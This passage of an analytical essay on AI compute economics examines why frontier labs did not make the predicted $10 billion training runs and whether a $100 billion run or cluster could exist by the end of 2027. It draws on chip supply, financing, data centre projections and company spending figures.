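Denain and Wu did look for indirect evidence. A company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu found the evidence inconclusive.

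By 2026 there was a further reason to spend on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI tools make a company's researchers four times as productive but its computing stays the same, progress speeds up only 2.1 times, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. A fourfold speedup also requires four times the computing. Tadepalli argues that this gave Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its research computing, and that once the expansion is counted, AI explains less than half of the recent acceleration in the company's research. The evaluator METR had put AI's contribution at 80 percent.

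Coding agents also need computing power, and OpenAI researchers' use of them has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Emberson valued this use at the prices outside customers pay, which may be well above what it costs OpenAI. But this growth came in 2026, so it can't explain why there were no larger runs in 2024 or 2025.

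### Gains without a bigger pre-training run

Developers found in 2024 that they could greatly improve a pre-trained model by using reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that this kind of training probably brought higher marginal returns than more pre-training. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that there was still "a lot of low-hanging fruit in reasoning" and that pre-training was on hold until those returns slowed down.

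GPT-5 is the clearest case of a break from ever-larger pre-training runs. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much pre-training computation as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI's researchers estimated that it used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer argues that OpenAI was under pressure to release something better in the summer of 2025 and could not have finished a much larger pre-training run by then. The drop in pre-training is an outside estimate, and the motive is inferred from the market.

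Longer reasoning also moves costs from training to answering questions. A model that reasons for several minutes uses far more computation per answer, and the developer pays for it each time a customer asks something. But the saving on training was unlikely to last. Epoch AI's researchers expected that post-training could keep growing at its 2025 rate for little more than a year. Reinforcement learning is part of the final training run, so heavy use of it eventually makes the run more expensive.

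Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but Amodei had argued that developers would spend the savings on training a smarter model. If he was right, better algorithms alone would not have held down the cost of the largest runs.

Brute-force scaling may have come to look like a poor investment. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", though he is one expert speaking about one model.

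### The disappointment of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and gave other developers a reason to hesitate over large training runs. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the informal name for an update of Anthropic's mid-sized model. If so, a run that cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars produced a model that was worse than a smaller one at one of the most profitable uses of AI.

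The poor reception plausibly discouraged OpenAI from training a larger successor, but You was an outsider describing what they believed the company thought. The reception also came too late to affect any run that finished in 2024, and it does not explain why Google, which had its own research and chips, didn't do a $10 billion run.

### Too few chips and too many customers

The shortage of chips comes closest to fully explaining why the money didn't go into single training runs in 2025. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its chips for three months. He called doing so "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments.

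At $2 per chip-hour, running 250,000 chips for ninety days costs about $1.1 billion. A $10 billion run of the same length would have needed 2.3 million chips, more than four times as many as OpenAI had. OpenAI therefore had too few chips for such a run, whatever its managers thought about the value of scale.

This is evidence that chips were scarce, but it does not show that suppliers delivered new ones late. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, said that projects such as Stargate and Colossus 2 take time to build. Late deliveries may have made the shortage worse, but any effect on a particular run is conjecture. The shortage eased quickly. By December 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, and the same 250,000-chip run would have taken only a seventh of them.

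Lack of money was probably not the obstacle, at least by 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom had promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. These lenders can seize chips or a building after a default, whereas a failed training run leaves nothing to seize, so the loans are better evidence about financing for clusters than for runs.

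Customers took a large part of the new capacity. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on serving its models in 2025, with 40 to 50 percent of that going to free users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Anthropic turned to short-term contracts, and Nolan reports that it gave their high price as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company that is short of computing gives up a lot of revenue if it reserves most of its chips for one training run.

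Very large models are also expensive to serve. By the rule Amodei described to Midha, a run with ten times the computation produces a model about 3.2 times as large, and the cost of each answer rises roughly in proportion. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent $4 billion on serving users. If each answer had cost 3.2 times as much, OpenAI would have spent nearly $13 billion to serve the same number of answers.

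That sum shows why a developer might prefer a smaller model, but there is little direct evidence that any company cancelled a run for this reason. The pressure to choose smaller models may also have eased since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

A frontier model also has little time to earn back its cost. OpenAI had about $2 billion left from GPT-5's four months after subtracting the cost of serving. A $10 billion run would have needed five times as much to break even in that time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

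### Did larger models return in 2026?

Single training runs have probably grown, but no published figure confirms it. Most of the constraints on their size have loosened. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about elevenfold in two years. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to use more pre-training computation than GPT-4.5.

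Epoch AI's 2026 summary listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would have reached 10^27 by the end of 2025. You (2025) expected no pre-training run of that size until 2027. Either growth slowed, or developers did larger runs and did not disclose the details.

Even a training run of 10^27 operations would cost far less than the $10 billion or $100 billion that executives predicted. It would cost about $1 billion at the price per operation that Epoch AI estimates xAI paid for Grok 4, and less on newer chips.

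### Right about the spending, wrong about the run?

A defender of the forecasts could say that AI companies spent the predicted amounts on time, but spread them across thousands of computing jobs instead of a single training run. Spending in 2025 gives this argument some support. Amodei had expected models costing "several billion" that year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, and OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research compute.

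Sevilla and colleagues come closest to estimating the full cost of one model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, including salaries and unrelated projects. Over the whole year, computing made up about $8 billion of an estimated $15 billion, and the same proportion would put GPT-5's computing at $2.7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues offered the $5 billion only as an illustration, because nobody can cleanly assign research to individual models, but "a few billion" is still a fair description of GPT-5's full cost.

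Even under this defence, the forecast growth rate was too high, because total budgets rose far less than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Amodei also knew the difference between the cost of one model and a company's total spending, since he explained it in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek.

Executives expected costs to rise because each improvement in ability would require a much bigger training run. Spending did grow, but for about two years developers got many of their gains from reinforcement learning, better algorithms and the experiments behind them. The executives had therefore identified only part of the reason for the growth.

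The difference matters most for competitors. If reaching the frontier takes a $10 billion run, a company without $10 billion can't reach it. If it takes billions of dollars of exploration followed by a run costing several hundred million, a rival can wait for the leader to find out what works and then, as Denain and Wu point out, reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The rival stays behind the leader, so total spending still limits who can be first, but it is a much weaker limit on who can follow a few months later.

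## Could a $100 billion training run happen by the end of 2027?

A $100 billion training run by the end of 2027 is close to impossible, because no developer will have enough computing power in time to spend that much on one model. A $100 billion cluster is more realistic, since companies already plan sites of that size, but none is likely to finish one before 2028.

Amodei's own forecasts for 2027 were looser. He put the cost of models at "ten or a hundred billion" dollars, a forecast that a single $10 billion model would satisfy, and he spoke of "ambitions" to build $100 billion clusters.

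### How much computing would the run take?

Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach about $160 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027. A hundred-day training run that used all the company's computing would then cost $44 billion. Even in the last hundred days of 2027, such a run would cost only about $60 billion.

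No company would use all its computing for one model. At the three developers with comparable figures, final training runs used between a tenth and a quarter of research compute. If those shares applied to the whole $160 billion, including the money for serving customers, Anthropic would spend $16 billion to $40 billion a year on the final runs of all its models together.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that the extrapolated fourfold growth is close to right. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, mostly for computing. It spent roughly $21 billion in the previous 12 months, so the contracts it has already signed imply more than threefold growth, and it can add short-term ones. But even the full $70.7 billion would not pay for a $100 billion training run.

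OpenAI is in a similar position. It expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an illustrative figure. The table shows what a hundred-day run would cost at 2026 prices if it used all the computing capacity in each row.

| Computing available | Scale | Cost of a hundred-day run on all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2027, if spending grows fourfold | $160 billion a year | $44 billion |
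| OpenAI, 2027, if spending grows threefold | $150 billion a year | $41 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2027, by its capacity forecast | 12 gigawatts | $28 billion |
| The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, late 2026 | 15.7 gigawatts | $37 billion |

A $100 billion run of that length needs about 43 gigawatts, nearly three times the combined capacity of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, though its list leaves out many smaller data centres. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would also need 21 million H100s or their equivalent, more than the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

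A longer run needs less power, but it has to start sooner. A $100 billion run lasting all of 2027 would need about 12 gigawatts from the first day, but OpenAI and Anthropic are each forecast to have only 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

Past trends suggest that the most expensive run by then will cost much less than $100 billion. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, the largest run would cost about $4 billion at the end of 2027. If they grew 3.5 times a year, it would cost about $11 billion. An $11 billion run would make Amodei's statement to Tangen true just before its deadline, because he said "ten or a hundred billion". It would also prove Suleyman wrong, since he ruled out a $10 billion run before September 2028.

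### Which $100 billion sites are companies building?

At 2026 prices, a $100 billion cluster would have about 2.6 gigawatts of computing equipment, roughly twice the size of Colossus 2 in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, the most expensive site in Epoch AI's projections, will have cost $85.7 billion when its last nine buildings open in 2028. OpenAI will use a smaller campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts at $66.3 billion.

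Two other proposed projects could reach $100 billion. In one, the utility NextEra and the investment firm Brookfield want to build a data center campus at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky (Tamborrino, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026). The campus would cost "up to" $100 billion (Stanciuc, *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky*, 2026), and operation is expected in 2032 (Mullick, *Brookfield, NextEra plan $100 billion Kentucky AI data center campus*, 2026).

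The other is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, whose reported cost varies fourfold. In July 2026 Meta raised its budget for the site from $10 billion to $50 billion and its planned size to 5 gigawatts, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost above $200 billion. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost $190 billion, so the $50 billion figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

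| Site | Owner or developer | Users | Projected cost | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | $58.0 billion | early 2027 |
| Hyperion, first phase, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | $61.8 billion | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | $72.9 billion | March 2028 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | $85.7 billion | May 2028 |
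| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | $66.3 billion | late 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra | – | up to $100 billion | 2032 |
| Hyperion at 5 gigawatts | Meta | Meta | $50 billion to more than $200 billion | – |

Only Colossus 2 should reach its projected size before the end of 2027. Even if Epoch AI's power figure for Colossus 2 is too low by a factor of 1.4, Epoch's usual margin of error, the site would still cost only about $81 billion. Three companies share it, so a single run is unlikely to use all of it.

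Epoch AI, which checks satellite images and permits, lists no $100 billion site due by the end of 2027. A site of this size takes about two years to build, so construction would already be well under way. Extending the past trend would put the opening of such a site shortly before the end of 2027, because the cost of the most expensive operating site rose from $15.1 billion in June 2025 to about $47 billion in late November 2026.

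The dates are more likely to slip than to move earlier. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned part of the campus, and the projected date is now eight months later.

It is harder to say whether a $100 billion cluster is *under construction*. Fairwater would qualify if Epoch AI's projection is 17 percent too low, which is well within its usual margin of error. Meta has been building at Hyperion since 2024, and the finished campus would cost far more than $100 billion. However, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence yet that Meta will build all 5 gigawatts there. The power supply Meta has arranged fits a first phase of about 1.6 gigawatts.

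A looser definition of "cluster" would make the claim easy to meet. OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites have more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Epoch AI, and together would cost well over $200 billion at 2026 prices. But they are spread across five states, and most will not be complete until late 2028.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are large enough to make a $100 billion run look affordable. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 put them at $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. An amendment eight days later raised those figures to $900.9 billion and $451.6 billion. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

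Anthropic's computing contracts commit it to $70.7 billion in the first 12 months and about $381 billion over the next 39 months, to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Unless Anthropic signs further contracts, a $100 billion run would use most of a year's contracted computing even at the end of the decade.

Much of the money is owed whether or not Anthropic needs the computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum owed on those terms at $276 billion, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, which protects it if a data centre is late but not if customer demand comes later than expected. Anthropic also has a series of agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini.

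### Could more money speed things up?

The best argument for faster growth is that lenders have so far been willing to finance it. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing, based on the nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's construction programme.

The largest deal in that programme shows how a developer can obtain chips it couldn't afford to buy. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt.

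Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, describe the deal as the first of many. They want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several AI developers through 2028. That would cost about $760 billion at 2026 prices, but would supply less than half the power needed for a single 100-day training run costing $100 billion.

Epoch AI studied only one company's programme, and the loans depended heavily on guarantees from suppliers. Building 43 gigawatts would cost about $1.6 trillion. If suppliers had to guarantee the same share of that as Broadcom did of the first deal, they would be promising to cover losses on about $1.4 trillion of debt. The largest cloud companies also have less cash to spare. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

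More money also can't shorten construction by much, so a loan agreed in mid-2027 would mostly pay for capacity that opens in 2029. When Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic had not ordered far more computing for 2027, Amodei answered in part, as Ma quotes him, that "it can't be produced".

Supply should become a tighter limit after 2027. Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, so they could grow for a while by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, keeping up fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

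### The bankruptcy argument

Amodei warned in February 2026 that a one-year mistake in timing could bankrupt a developer, because he was uncertain about revenue. He was confident that AI at the level of "a country of geniuses" could arrive within one to two years, but much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take another year or two, or at the extreme five.

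Anthropic's later figures illustrate the risk. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Suppose the company contracts for $160 billion of computing a year from late 2027, expecting revenue to quadruple to $272 billion. If revenue only doubles, it falls $24 billion short of the computing bill, before salaries. If the growth comes a year late and revenue stays at $68 billion, the gap is $92 billion. That is slightly more than the roughly $90 billion that Anthropic would have raised, at the top of the price range, from the share sale and private placement it was preparing in November.

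Customers could create such a gap quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic stays bound by its contracts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized".

Anthropic appears to have followed Amodei's advice, at least for the near term. In December 2025 he said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is almost exactly what Anthropic was already earning in a year, so it could nearly cover those payments without growing, though it would have nothing left for staff or other costs. Its later commitments depend on growth.

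Amodei's argument doesn't rule out rapid growth in computing, since Anthropic's own spending grew about fourfold in the year he made it. The argument is much stronger against a single $100 billion training run, because a developer would have to pay for the run before the model earned anything, whereas computing reserved for customers earns money as they use it.

### What would settle the claims?

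To confirm a $100 billion run, a developer would have to finish it by December 31, 2027 and disclose how many chip-hours it used and what they cost. At $2 an hour, $100 billion buys about 50 billion H100-hours or the equivalent. If no developer has 43 gigawatts of capacity by the deadline, nobody can have done the run in a hundred days. A six-month run would have needed about 24 gigawatts.

The "ambitions" that Amodei predicted for clusters already exist, so that part of his forecast came true early. Evidence of a $100 billion cluster under construction would be physical work on a single campus that will hold at least 2.6 gigawatts of computing equipment, the amount that corresponds to $100 billion at 2026 prices. At Hyperion, that would mean foundations and power connections for about another gigawatt beyond the first phase. For a cluster to count as in use, the chips and buildings operating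 at one site on December 31, 2027 would have to be worth $100 billion, excluding planned additions.
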